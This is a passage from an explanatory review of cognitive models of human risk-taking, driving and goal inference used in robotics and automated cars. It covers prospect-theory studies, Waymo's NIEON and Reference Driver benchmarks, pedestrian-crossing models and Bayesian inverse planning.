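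The data behind the textbook curves lead to the same failure. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their parameters from 25 graduate students, and the median student valued a 25% chance of $100 at exactly $25 and a 5% chance at $14. Interpolating between those figures puts the value of a 20% chance of $105 at a little over $20. People stop seeking risk and start avoiding it at about this probability, so the theory gives little indication of which they will do.

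Ordinary expected utility, shown in the last row of the table, may be a simpler repair. It uses undistorted probabilities and a value curve that flattens out, and any exponent below 0.97 makes the stable tower the better choice. The noisily rational model failed partly because the robot treated points as the person's actual rewards. Kwon and colleagues list among their limitations that the robot has to know the rewards and probabilities in advance. Even if points are taken at face value, the unstable tower is the better choice only if its chance of standing is above a threshold slightly over 19%. Nobody can tell 19% from 20% after watching a few towers, so calling the choice of the stable tower a mistake seems harsh.

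### Odds that people see for themselves

Tversky and Kahneman's students read the probabilities on a screen, while the tower builders saw towers stand or fall. Seeing outcomes changes how people treat rare events, as feedback did in the 2015 competition. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. In the experiments it covered, people could try each option as often as they liked before making a choice that counted. People who read the odds generally choose as if rare events are more likely than they are, while those who learn the odds by trying the options choose as if rare events are less likely than they are.

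The main reason is that people stop trying too soon. Someone who builds the unstable tower five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it stand, which would leave them little reason to build it again. This could easily explain some of the caution in the laboratory, where people learned the odds during practice trials.

It doesn't explain the online answers as well. Every online participant watched five videos of the unstable tower, which stayed standing in one, so they all saw the correct success rate of 20%. Wulff and colleagues found that the description–experience gap persists even when experience matches the true odds, and that people may weight probabilities differently when one option is safe and the other risky. But the evidence conflicts. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, describe analyses in which people overweight rare events they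 have seen more strongly than those they have read about, which would make the unstable tower more attractive. Some online participants may just have disliked the idea of a tower collapsing, regardless of the reward. Another possible explanation, based on BEAST, is that people who imagine between one and three attempts at the unstable tower will, more often than not, imagine only collapses.

Tiede and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people read about one option and tried out the other. In these mixed choices, people distorted payoffs and probabilities in the same way for both options. How people learned about one option affects how they judge the other, so a designer can't assign one bias to the robot someone has used for a year and another to the new model they know from a leaflet.

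### Several steps at once

Kwon and colleagues ran a better test of the theory in an appendix. Seventeen people played two maze games in which they could see the rewards, but there was a 5% chance that they were in a version of the maze with different rewards. The researchers fitted each model to a person's moves in one game and used it to predict that person's moves in the other. The prospect-theory model's predictions were better by a statistically significant margin, so its extra parameters had captured something about these people that carried over from one game to the other.

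The choices also support the theory's account of small probabilities. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen accepted about 0.9 points to avoid a route that usually earned 1.6 but had a 5% chance of losing 10, although that route was worth slightly more on average. A value curve that flattens out can explain why players avoided the risky route, but not why they gave up 2 points for a small chance of 25. The textbook parameters predict both choices, so they work much better for this maze than for the tower.

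The maze took many moves, whereas the other experiments involved a single decision, so the researchers calculated the value of each position as if the person would plan perfectly from there on, and applied prospect theory only to the next move. Applying prospect theory to a series of decisions always requires a choice like this, because the result depends on where the distortion enters. Suppose the unstable tower has two stages, with a 40% chance of surviving the first and a 50% chance of surviving the second. Overall it still stands 20% of the time. If people distort that overall chance, its weight is 0.26, but if they distort the chance at each stage, the combined weight is 0.37 × 0.42, or about 0.16. The value of the unstable tower then falls from 15.7 to 9.3, and the textbook parameters favour the stable one. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025)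 addresses how to combine the theory with decisions over many steps.

### Pushing against a robot

The tower builders risked only points, whereas *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which ten people faced a physical risk. Participants held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target 25 centimetres away. The robot either helped by moving towards the target or disturbed them by pulling sideways. A screen showed the chance of a disturbance, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Before each reach, participants could relax or push to the right. Pushing took effort but guarded against a sideways pull.

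Five people almost always pushed, whatever the chance of a disturbance. Some said they trusted themselves more than the robot, or cared only about succeeding. The other five pushed more often as the chance of a disturbance rose. When it was 10%, they typically pushed in fewer than 10% of trials, and when it was 90%, most of them pushed in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues interpret this pattern as underestimating small risks and overestimating large ones, and as broadly consistent with prospect theory.

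Neither reading is convincing. In prospect theory, people normally overweight small probabilities, which is the reverse. The pattern can also be explained without any distortion. In the paper's own model, where success is worth 1 and failure −1, pushing is worthwhile when twice the chance of a disturbance exceeds the penalty for effort. For a person whose effort penalty is 1.3, that means any chance above 65%. Such a person should never push at 10% and always push at 90%, even if they judge both probabilities perfectly.

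The fitted parameters were also unstable. Two participants behaved so similarly that logistic regression gave them nearly the same curve, but their prospect-theory fits implied that they distorted probabilities in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues report that these estimates changed a lot with the fitting program's starting values, and that the regression matched the choices about as well with two parameters as prospect theory did with four. They don't claim that prospect theory is the best model for this setting. The split between the two groups is probably more useful for a robot, because after a handful of trials the robot can identify someone who always pushes.

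### Inferring a person's attitude to risk

A robot that infers people's goals has a further reason to model their attitude to risk, because otherwise it will mistake caution for a liking for the safer option itself. Suppose a robot sees people build the stable tower 75% of the time and assumes that they maximise expected reward with β = 1. It must then conclude that the stable tower is worth about 22.1 points to them, and would expect them to prefer it to another tower that never falls and pays 21. That prediction is wrong if people care only about earning points and avoiding risk.

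Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested how much this matters for a robot that moves among pedestrians. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions, each with a range of possible outcomes such as progress towards the goal or a collision. One learning program assumed that users follow expected utility, while another estimated the reward function and the parameters of prospect theory together. The second program chose better actions in new scenes when the simulated users followed prospect theory, but the first did better when they followed expected utility, because the extra parameters then only made learning harder. The more elaborate model is therefore useful only if real users respond to risk roughly as prospect theory describes, which an experiment without real users can't establish.

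*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) had already used prospect theory in both forward and inverse models, together with a limit on how deeply people reason about each other. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) developed an agent that adapts to a partner whose attitude to risk is unknown. In simulation, it coordinated better with such partners than an agent that modeled them as rational.

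A robot could also ask people which tower they would build. *Probabilistic risk sensitivity and loss aversion in cumulative prospect theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) describes people's attitudes to risk by the probability at which they would switch from a sure outcome to a gamble. Someone who maximises points switches to the unstable tower when it stands 19% of the time. Someone with the textbook parameters switches at about 16%, and someone with the same value curve who uses the true probabilities switches at 23%. Asking about a tower that stands 20% of the time would therefore separate the last two people, but asking about one that stands half the time would not, because both would build it.

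Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate this kind of questioning. Their program starts with a list of possible risk attitudes and asks the person to choose between two options. After each answer, it updates the probability of each attitude and uses the answers so far to choose the next question. It allows for answers that don't match the person's real attitude, perhaps because the person is tired or nearly indifferent between the options. Liu, Liu and Wei prove that, under certain conditions, the program converges on the right attitude at a roughly exponential rate in the number of questions, provided that attitude is on the list.

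They tested the method in numerical experiments on finance, where an adviser can reasonably ask a client to compare two portfolios. A person carrying a tray past a robot has less patience for such questions. Answers to questions with stated probabilities may also not reflect the person's attitude to the robot's risks, most of which they will learn by working next to it.

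## Models of drivers and pedestrians for automated cars

Engineers use cognitive models of drivers and pedestrians in two ways. During testing, they can put a simulated human driver into the same emergency as the automated car and use that driver's performance as a benchmark. On the road, the car can use a model to predict whether a pedestrian will step out or another driver will pull into a gap, often with only a second or two to do so. Both uses require an accurate model, but setting a benchmark also requires someone to decide which human driver the car should have to match.

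### When the clock starts

The simplest benchmark is a driver who brakes a fixed time after a hazard appears, and UN rules for automated lane keeping on motorways use a model of this kind. One influential estimate of the response time to brake lights is 1.25 seconds. But in four simulator experiments where the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from about 1 second to more than 3, largely because the experimenters chose different gaps between the cars and different braking rates. *Benchmarking AV Safety*, from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, points out that a fixed time makes people seem slower than they are in sudden emergencies and faster than they are in gradual ones.

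It is also hard to say when a hazard appears. A driver may watch a car approach on a side road for several seconds before it becomes clear that the car won't give way. Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", measures response time from the first surprising evidence. Brake lights are surprising on an open motorway but not in front of a red traffic light, where the driver behind already expects the car to stop.

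After that, the timing depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. In what psychologists call evidence accumulation, a person adds up evidence for acting until the total reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, people respond faster and are less likely to respond too late, but they have more false alarms.

NIEON approximates this process with two timestamps. People watching recordings of real conflicts mark the first surprising moment and the moment when the danger should be obvious. If the hazard is a car ahead, the second moment comes when its image in the driver's eye is growing by 0.05 radians per second. This growth is known as looming, and for a car straight ahead it is roughly

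looming = width of the car × closing speed / distance²

A driver closing at 5 metres per second on a car 1.8 metres wide would reach that rate about 13 metres away. The interval between the two moments is the ramp-up time. For 36 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes with attentive drivers, the best-fitting line was

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The model predicts a response after about 0.9 seconds if the danger becomes obvious within half a second, and after about 2.0 seconds if the danger takes three seconds to become obvious. In the slower case, a fixed response time of 1.25 seconds would make the driver react 0.8 seconds too early, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 16 metres.

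Ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in those 36 events. NIEON nevertheless uses a single predicted time for each situation, so it represents a typical attentive response and leaves out the slow responses attentive people sometimes make.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, first posted in 2022 by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compared NIEON with the company's own system. The researchers started from the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers with a simulated Waymo car.

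In 36 of the simulations, the Waymo car had to respond to someone else's mistake and had some chance of avoiding a crash. Its ordinary driving was enough in 20 of these, for example because it slowed down early. The other 16 required hard braking or swerving, and the researchers ran NIEON only on those. NIEON started from the position and speed the Waymo car had reached, waited for its predicted response time, and then braked at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, with or without a swerve.

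Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Waymo's system did better mainly because it responded sooner. NIEON had not begun to react before the impact in three of the six crashes it failed to prevent.

These are small numbers. Both systems avoided all seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and head-on traffic, and they differed in only two of the nine at intersections. The comparison also covers only emergency responses. Because NIEON is given the same speed as the car under test, a car that approached every junction too fast would put the benchmark at the same disadvantage. In a mild example from the study, the Waymo car was travelling at the speed limit, slightly faster than the original driver had been, so NIEON ended up with a higher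 injury risk than in the real crash.

Scanlon and colleagues say they did not aim to set a safety target, but Waymo does use NIEON in decisions about its cars. Kusano and colleagues (2022) describe a testing programme in which the model helps form an acceptance criterion. In it, Waymo runs each new software release through thousands of simulated emergencies, and the company reports that its system consistently does as well as NIEON or better.

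### The Reference Driver

NIEON predicts when a person will react and then carries out a preset manoeuvre. Real drivers may brake, change their minds and swerve, depending on what the other car does. Waymo and Delft University of Technology built a successor that can adapt in this way, which Waymo calls the Reference Driver (ReD). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) describes the model. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo.

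Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act so that they observe what they expect and prefer. A fish expects and prefers to feel water around it, so it acts to stay there. A driver expects to keep moving at a chosen speed, stay in lane and not hit anything. When events threaten those expectations, the driver looks for a plan that would meet them.

The theory scores each plan by its expected free energy, and the best plan has the lowest score. Pragmatic value and epistemic value both lower the score. Pragmatic value, which works much like a reward function, measures how well the predicted outcomes match the driver's preferences, and epistemic value measures how much the driver would learn by following the plan. In ReD, pragmatic value favours the desired speed, the driver's own lane, gentle use of the controls and safe margins, and it penalises collisions according to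 the speed of impact.

The simulated driver perceives other cars' approach through looming, the rate at which their image expands, and can't detect looming below a threshold. Because looming falls with the square of distance, a car twice as far away must approach four times as fast before the driver notices. The driver then imagines many possible paths for the other car. Most of them follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane or giving way, because people who took every physically possible path seriously would brake for every oncoming car. Once the other car has broken a norm, the driver stops assuming that it will follow the norms again.

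The next step, deciding whether the current plan is still good enough, uses a measure of surprise based on earlier work at Waymo. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) trained a neural network on real traffic to predict where each road user would be a moment later, and compared the predictions with what happened. One standard measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the outcome, which is high when that probability is low. Binz and colleagues used the same measure to score Centaur. The Waymo researchers also designed their own measures for continuous quantities such as position, and these peaked clearly when a car suddenly cut in or braked.

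By that standard, a car that unexpectedly turned off the road would be surprising even if this helped the driver. ReD instead measures how badly the driver's current plan is likely to turn out. It adds this up over time, and when the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. Until then, the driver only extends the old one. The driver considers a limited number of new plans, since people under time pressure can't think of everything. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes the driver 0.2 seconds.

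In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

### Three emergencies

Schumann and colleagues tested ReD in three kinds of emergency. They adjusted its parameters by hand to fit the first two and kept the same settings for the third.

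The first was a car braking ahead. In 896 simulations, response times rose with the gap between the cars, roughly as earlier experiments had found for people. The simulated driver also braked harder when a crash was closer, as people do. At low speeds it usually just braked, and at higher speeds it usually swerved as well. Existing studies of people broadly agree with this, but are not detailed enough to check the predicted proportions.

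In the second scenario, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane. The human data came from *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study at the University of Leeds with 21 or 22 drives for each of three angles of approach. When the other car crossed at a steep angle, most people avoided it by steering behind it, towards the opposite lane. When it only partly entered their lane, they typically passed it on the side nearer the road's edge. At the angle in between, it headed straight at them, and most crashed.

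Because the time available was the same in all three cases, Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes to uncertainty about where the other car would go, which left people without a clear way out. People typically braked or steered 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the drift began. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes this kind of delay as a stimulus–wait–response pattern. A benchmark with a fixed reaction time would not account for the waiting.

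ReD reproduced the pattern of escapes and crashes. Its simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs at the middle angle and 6% at the shallow one. When the driver could consider ten times as many plans, those rates fell to 52% and 3%. Limited planning therefore accounts for some of the crashes, and uncertainty about the other car probably accounts for many of the rest.

The third test used a Canadian simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues, in which a car turned right on a red light into the participant's lane. The car either pulled away from the stop line when the participant was about four seconds away, or drove through without stopping when the participant was much closer. Like the participants, ReD avoided most crashes in the first case and often crashed in the second. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is the paper's strongest result because nobody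 had tuned the model to these data.

### Taking the model apart

To find out which parts mattered, Schumann and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Part removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Responses far too fast in all three emergencies |
| Random variation in the other car's predicted path | No crashes with the oncoming or turning car, unlike people |
| Pedal delay | Braking about 0.2 seconds earlier |
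| Looming (the driver sees speeds and distances directly) | Braking too early when the car ahead is far away |
| Looming threshold only | Almost the same as removing looming |
| Traffic norms | Almost no crashes at the intersection, but far too much caution in ordinary traffic |
| Epistemic value | Little change |

Several of these changes made the simulated driver safer than people. Without traffic norms, for example, it didn't expect the turning car to give way and so reacted in time, but it would be intolerable in normal traffic. The version without random variation avoided the oncoming car because it predicted a single path, which happened to be right. If the other driver had swung back into their own lane, an early swerve could have caused a head-on collision.

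Without evidence accumulation, the driver avoided every crash with the car that turned without stopping. However, it braked so early for the shallow oncoming car that it stopped while still partly in that car's path and could no longer steer out of it.

The last row matters for the theory because epistemic value, the part of active inference that ordinary planning methods tend to lack, did almost nothing in these emergencies. Schumann and colleagues accept that without it their model would be conceptually similar to an existing control method that plans under uncertainty. They keep it because it affects behaviour when something blocks the driver's view. The tests therefore support the combination of looming, norms, accumulation and limited planning much more than they support active inference itself.

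With the oncoming car, ReD still tends to brake slightly too early and steer slightly too late. At the shallow angle, it typically steers at least half a second after people do. Changing the surprise threshold can't correct both errors, because it makes braking and steering both earlier or both later. Schumann and colleagues suspect that people differ in whether they prefer to brake or swerve. ReD uses one set of preferences for everyone, which probably also explains why its response times vary less than people's.

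The model also assumes that the other car never reacts to the driver. This assumption is tolerable for the last few seconds before a crash, but in most traffic, people adjust to each other.

### Who goes first

When a pedestrian wants to cross in front of an approaching car, the pedestrian and the driver each have to predict what the other will do. In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) began with five things people do in this situation. Drivers speed up to claim priority, or stop unnecessarily far back to invite a pedestrian to cross. Pedestrians hesitate both when a car is giving way and when it isn't, and they often start crossing before a yielding car has fully stopped. The researchers then combined psychological theories until one model could produce all five behaviours.

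In the first version of the model, the simulated people looked half a second ahead and weighed progress against effort and the danger of collision. Of the observed behaviours, this version could explain only hesitating in front of a yielding car and setting off before the car had stopped. The drivers' signals appeared once the model combined theory of mind with a longer view of the future. Theory of mind alone was not enough, because someone who looks only half a second ahead sees no benefit in influencing another person.

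Each simulated person scores an action by averaging over what the other person might do in response:

value of action = sum over responses of P(response given action) × value of the action if that response follows

The model uses game theory to calculate these probabilities, applying the noisily rational model's exponential formula to how good each response would be for the other person. Suppose a driver approaching a crossing expects the pedestrian to go first 60% of the time if the driver brakes just enough to stop, and 90% of the time if the driver brakes harder. If the pedestrian goes, the outcome is worth 0.50 to the driver after gentle braking and 0.45 after hard braking, which is less comfortable. If the pedestrian waits, the outcome is worth 0.10 either way, because the driver slowed down for nothing. The expected value is then 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34 for gentle braking and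 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.415 for hard braking. The driver therefore brakes harder and stops short of the line, which signals to the pedestrian that it is safe to cross.

The fifth behaviour, hesitating in front of a car that isn't giving way, came from imperfect vision. Simulated pedestrians judge the car's position with random error and combine successive glimpses, as in Wang's later pedestrian model. They are as likely to overestimate the car's arrival time as to underestimate it. But a car that arrives earlier than expected could kill them, while one that arrives later does them no harm, so the uncertainty makes crossing less attractive and they slow down.

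Evidence accumulation then determines when people act. At each step, the accumulated value of an action moves part of the way towards its current value, and the person acts when the accumulated value exceeds the value of carrying on as before by a set threshold. If the accumulated value moves a tenth of the way every tenth of a second and the threshold is 0.3, a new action with an advantage of 0.5 takes 0.9 seconds to trigger, while one with an advantage of 1 takes 0.4 seconds.

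Markkula and colleagues tested the combined model in two experiments. In the first, 60 people in virtual reality made 7,200 decisions about crossing in front of cars. When a car was giving way, some people crossed early and others waited until it had almost stopped. Only versions of the model with both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception, the method of combining glimpses, predicted these two peaks in crossing times. In the second, 32 pairs of drivers and pedestrians met 1,280 times in linked simulators. The model predicted well how the chance of each going first depended on the timing and on whether there was a zebra crossing.

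The researchers did not fit the model's parameters to either experiment, which makes the agreement more convincing. But they had discarded parameter settings that tended to leave simulated people standing still indefinitely, and they used the first experiment to choose among versions of the model. The simulated drivers also speed up to claim priority much less than real drivers do. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of theories, or simple rules of thumb, might explain the same behaviour.

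### Against data-driven predictors

Explaining five behaviours in a simulator does not guarantee good predictions on real roads. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) tested a two-car version of the model, called Commotions, against data-driven predictors. This required first making the model about 10,000 times faster. Two of the paper's five authors had also helped to build the original model.

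The task was to predict whether a driver would go in front of a car that had priority or wait for it to pass. One dataset came from drone recordings of German roundabouts, and two came from simulators, one covering left turns and the other crossroads. The study compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts paths. The researchers split each dataset at random ten times and made one deliberately hard split, in which the test set contained the smallest gaps that drivers had accepted and the largest they had refused.

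Commotions did best at predicting paths. On the random roundabout splits, its predicted positions were off by 1.08 metres on average, compared with 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression. It beat Trajectron++ on this measure in all three datasets. The models mostly performed similarly at predicting whether a driver would go, though Trajectron++ was sometimes better.

The hard splits matter more, because the usual argument for cognitive models is that they should cope with behaviour that is rare in training data. On these splits, Commotions predicted whether drivers would go significantly better than logistic regression in six of eight comparisons. It was never significantly better than Trajectron++, and was worse in two of the six comparisons of these predictions on left turns and roundabouts. So the theory made predictions more robust than those of a simple statistical method,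 but gave no advantage over a good neural network.

Two features of the test complicate even that result. First, the researchers gave every model only the last two positions of two cars, because Commotions can't use anything else. Trajectron++ can also use a longer history and other vehicles nearby, so it would have more information in a real car. In the test, though, it did receive positions in two dimensions, while Commotions received only distances along a path. Second, Commotions predicts only whether and when a driver will go. Two copies of Trajectron++, one trained on drivers who went and one on drivers who waited, turned those predictions into paths. The most accurate paths in the test therefore came from a hybrid, as did the best predictions of gambles.

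The full two-sided simulation did not help either. A simpler version, which assumed the car with priority would keep its speed, did about as well on the random splits. On the hard splits, the simpler version was significantly better in 22% of comparisons and worse in 7%. Modelling how each road user anticipates the other was essential for explaining drivers' signals to pedestrians, but apparently less important for predicting whether someone will enter a roundabout.

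Data-driven models have a more basic problem with emergencies, which are rare in their training data. ReD's developers tested ADAPT, a recent neural network for predicting traffic, in the oncoming-car scenario, and it did not reproduce human behaviour well. They suggest that a learned model could instead supply the possible futures that ReD's simulated driver considers. They have also begun to remove the assumption that other road users don't react. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, by Schumann, Engström and colleagues, extends the active inference model to two people who respond to each other.

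Markkula and colleagues raise a difficulty that better data alone won't solve. Most prediction software estimates other people's movements as if from outside, but an automated car's own actions affect those movements. A pedestrian at a crossing may wait if the car brakes gently but go if it brakes hard.

### A typical driver and a careful one

A model can predict human drivers well and still be a poor standard for automated cars. In the scenario where a car drifts straight at the driver, ReD crashes 82% of the time. That is a successful prediction, because most people crashed too, but as a standard it would allow an automated car to crash four times out of five.

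That might be fair if no driver could do better, but letting the simulated driver consider more plans prevented more than a third of those crashes. A computer can compare many plans within a second more easily than a person can. A regulator could reasonably require a car to plan better than people do, while accepting that the car, like a person, can't know whether the other driver will swerve back. The benchmark would then drop some human limits and keep others. The tests of ReD's separate parts help here because they show roughly how many crashes each limit causes.

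Waymo makes different claims about the drivers its two benchmarks represent. It says that nobody drives like NIEON, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. It presents ReD as a "careful, competent human driver", but the researchers tuned ReD to people in ordinary driving studies who were not selected for care or skill. These people were at least driving, some on real roads and others in simulators, unlike those in the yellow-light survey. ReD is better than the average driver mainly because it is never distracted. In the Canadian study, about 10% of participants did not react at all before hitting the car that failed to stop, and ReD does not reproduce this failure to react.

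A careful driver not only pays attention but also slows down before a blind junction and leaves a longer gap in the rain. According to Waymo, ReD can model this kind of anticipation, which would address NIEON's largest limitation. The three published tests do not examine it, because the experimenters set up the conflict in advance in each test.

ReD's surprise threshold, the number of plans it evaluates and the norms it assumes others will follow can each make the benchmark easier or harder to beat. Schumann and colleagues set the parameters by hand and wrote separate norms for each scenario. These choices matter more because Waymo develops the benchmark it uses to judge its own cars. It also runs the comparison in its own simulator, and is working with regulators and the engineering body SAE to agree on how the industry should use such models.

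There is no sign that Waymo made the benchmark easy on purpose, and the close match with the Canadian drivers is evidence against it. Waymo has also released the research code, so outsiders can check how much the results depend on each setting. The licence covers only non-commercial use, which allows academic benchmarking but would not let a rival company freely use the model in its products. The benchmark would be more independent if a regulator fixed the settings from human data before any company submitted a car for testing.

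## Inferring a person's goal from their movements

Models of pedestrians usually start from a known goal, such as crossing the road, and predict the movements that follow. A robot in a shop or kitchen often has to do the reverse and work out where someone is going from how they move. People constantly make such inferences about one another, and roboticists have borrowed a psychological model of how they do it.

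Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that people infer someone's goal by imagining how a sensible person would pursue each possible goal and judging which one best explains what they saw. This amounts to using a planner to predict the actions each goal would lead to, then using Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is given the observed actions.

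The planner treats the surroundings as a Markov decision process in which every step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and it uses the noisily rational formula to allow for imperfect routes. Because the planner can calculate good routes in any layout, the observer doesn't need recordings of people walking through each room.

### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animations of a dot moving through simple mazes. They told 16 people that each dot was an alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. A wall extended up from the bottom of the maze. On its far side, A was at the top and B was at the bottom. In some mazes the wall had a gap.

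People interpreted the same movement differently depending on whether the wall in the maze had a gap. Without a gap, an alien heading for either A or B had to go round the top of the wall, so people rated the two goals about equally likely until it was past the wall. When there was a gap, people thought B less likely while the alien was still going round, because an alien that wanted B would have taken the short cut through the gap.

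The researchers compared four models of what people assume about goals. In the first, people assume that the alien has a single fixed goal, and in the second, that its goal can change along the way. In the third, they assume that it can have a subgoal, such as posting a letter on the way home. In the simplest model, people ignore most of the route and assume that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards.

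In a second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows how well each model's answers correlated with people's.

| Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
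| Can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed, with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest heading | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-heading rule did almost as well as the best planner in the first experiment, because most paths point clearly at one goal. It failed when the last few steps were equally consistent with goals A and B. People then rated A nearly twice as likely if the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, but the rule gave the two goals about the same rating. A robot could use the rule much of the time, but not to predict a route it hasn't seen.

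No model performed best in all three experiments, and the best-fitting β ranged from 0.5 to 5. People seem to change their assumptions to suit the task, so an engineer can't take one set of parameter values from these results.

Allowing the goal to change also keeps an observer from becoming too certain. Suppose there are two goals and a 5% chance at each step that the person switches to the other. Before the next step, the observer can never be more than 95% sure of the goal, however strong the past evidence is, so a clear turn towards the other goal quickly changes its estimate. An observer that assumes a fixed goal switches its estimate only when the new evidence outweighs all of the old.

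### What infants expect

The aliens differed in where they were going but not in how much they wanted to get there. A fuller account, the naive utility calculus, holds that people expect others to weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward of the goal − cost of the action

One model of how people infer goals from movements assumes that people act to get the most utility they can, that rewards and costs are separate things an observer can infer, and that the cost of an action depends on the person and the situation. Psychologists have long proposed that people reason about others in roughly this way, and according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children do so by the age of five.

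In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) found signs that infants already infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. They showed 80 infants cartoons of a character trying to reach one of two others. To reach the first, it jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the second, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the three jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first character is worth between 1 and 2 units to the jumper, and the second between 2 and 3.

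The infants then saw the jumper choose between the two characters with no barrier in the way. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and they looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the jumper chose the character it had made less effort to reach, compared with 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. The difference was modest and varied a lot between infants, but it appeared in all three experiments, which used barriers, ramps and gaps. The jumper had reached and refused each character equally often, so counting its choices would not have revealed which it preferred. This suggests that a robot should record how much effort someone makes to get an object as well as how often they choose it. The experiments covered only physical effort, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants treat risk or mental effort in the same way.

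### How much a detour reveals

Suppose a shopper is heading for either the tills or the bakery. Her route so far is the most direct way to the tills, but it is 2 metres longer than necessary for the bakery. In the noisily rational model, each extra metre multiplies a route's probability by exp(−β). If the two goals were equally likely at the start, the odds are now exp(2β) to 1 in favour of the tills.

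| β per metre | Odds for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

The same 2 metres can therefore be very weak evidence or almost conclusive, depending on β. Here β is measured per unit of distance, and 1 per metre is 0.01 per centimetre, so a value copied from another system is useless without its unit. The probability also depends on the prior. If only one shopper in ten is heading for the tills at that time of day, a β of 1 per metre gives A a probability of 45%.

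### Estimating β while the person walks

A robot that fixes β at 1.5 will make poor predictions when someone stops to check a phone. The robot can instead treat β as unknown and estimate it along with the goal, an approach called confidence-aware prediction. Fisac and colleagues published a version in 2018, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster one. Its model of people draws, among other sources, on *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier paper on the maze research by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe.

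The robot keeps a probability for each combination of goal and β. After each step, it multiplies each combination's probability by the probability of that step under that goal and β, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose β could be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the goal is known, and at each step the person either walks straight on or veers off in a way that adds 2 metres. The robot initially estimates a 26% chance that the person will veer off next. This estimate rises to 36% after they veer off once, and to 40% after they do so twice in a row. If they had instead walked straight for the first five steps, it would have fallen to 11%. A robot with β fixed at 1.5 would estimate 5% throughout.

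When people act unexpectedly, the robot's forecast therefore spreads over more of the floor and the robot gives them more room, but it can pass closer when they walk as predicted because the forecast narrows. β here serves as a measure of how much the robot should rely on its model, whatever the reason for the unexpected behaviour.

The calculation is slow if the robot goes through every position the person might reach. Lu and colleagues instead simulate 8,192 walkers at once on a graphics processor. Each walker draws a goal and a β from the current probabilities and takes noisily rational steps, and the walkers' final positions form the forecast. A ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 seconds. Ordinary code on the main processor took 2.5 seconds, during which a robot and a person walking towards each other would get about 6 metres closer. The reported 300-fold speedup compares these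 two times. Compiled code on the main processor took 0.23 seconds, so a fairer figure for the speedup from the graphics processor itself is about 30-fold.

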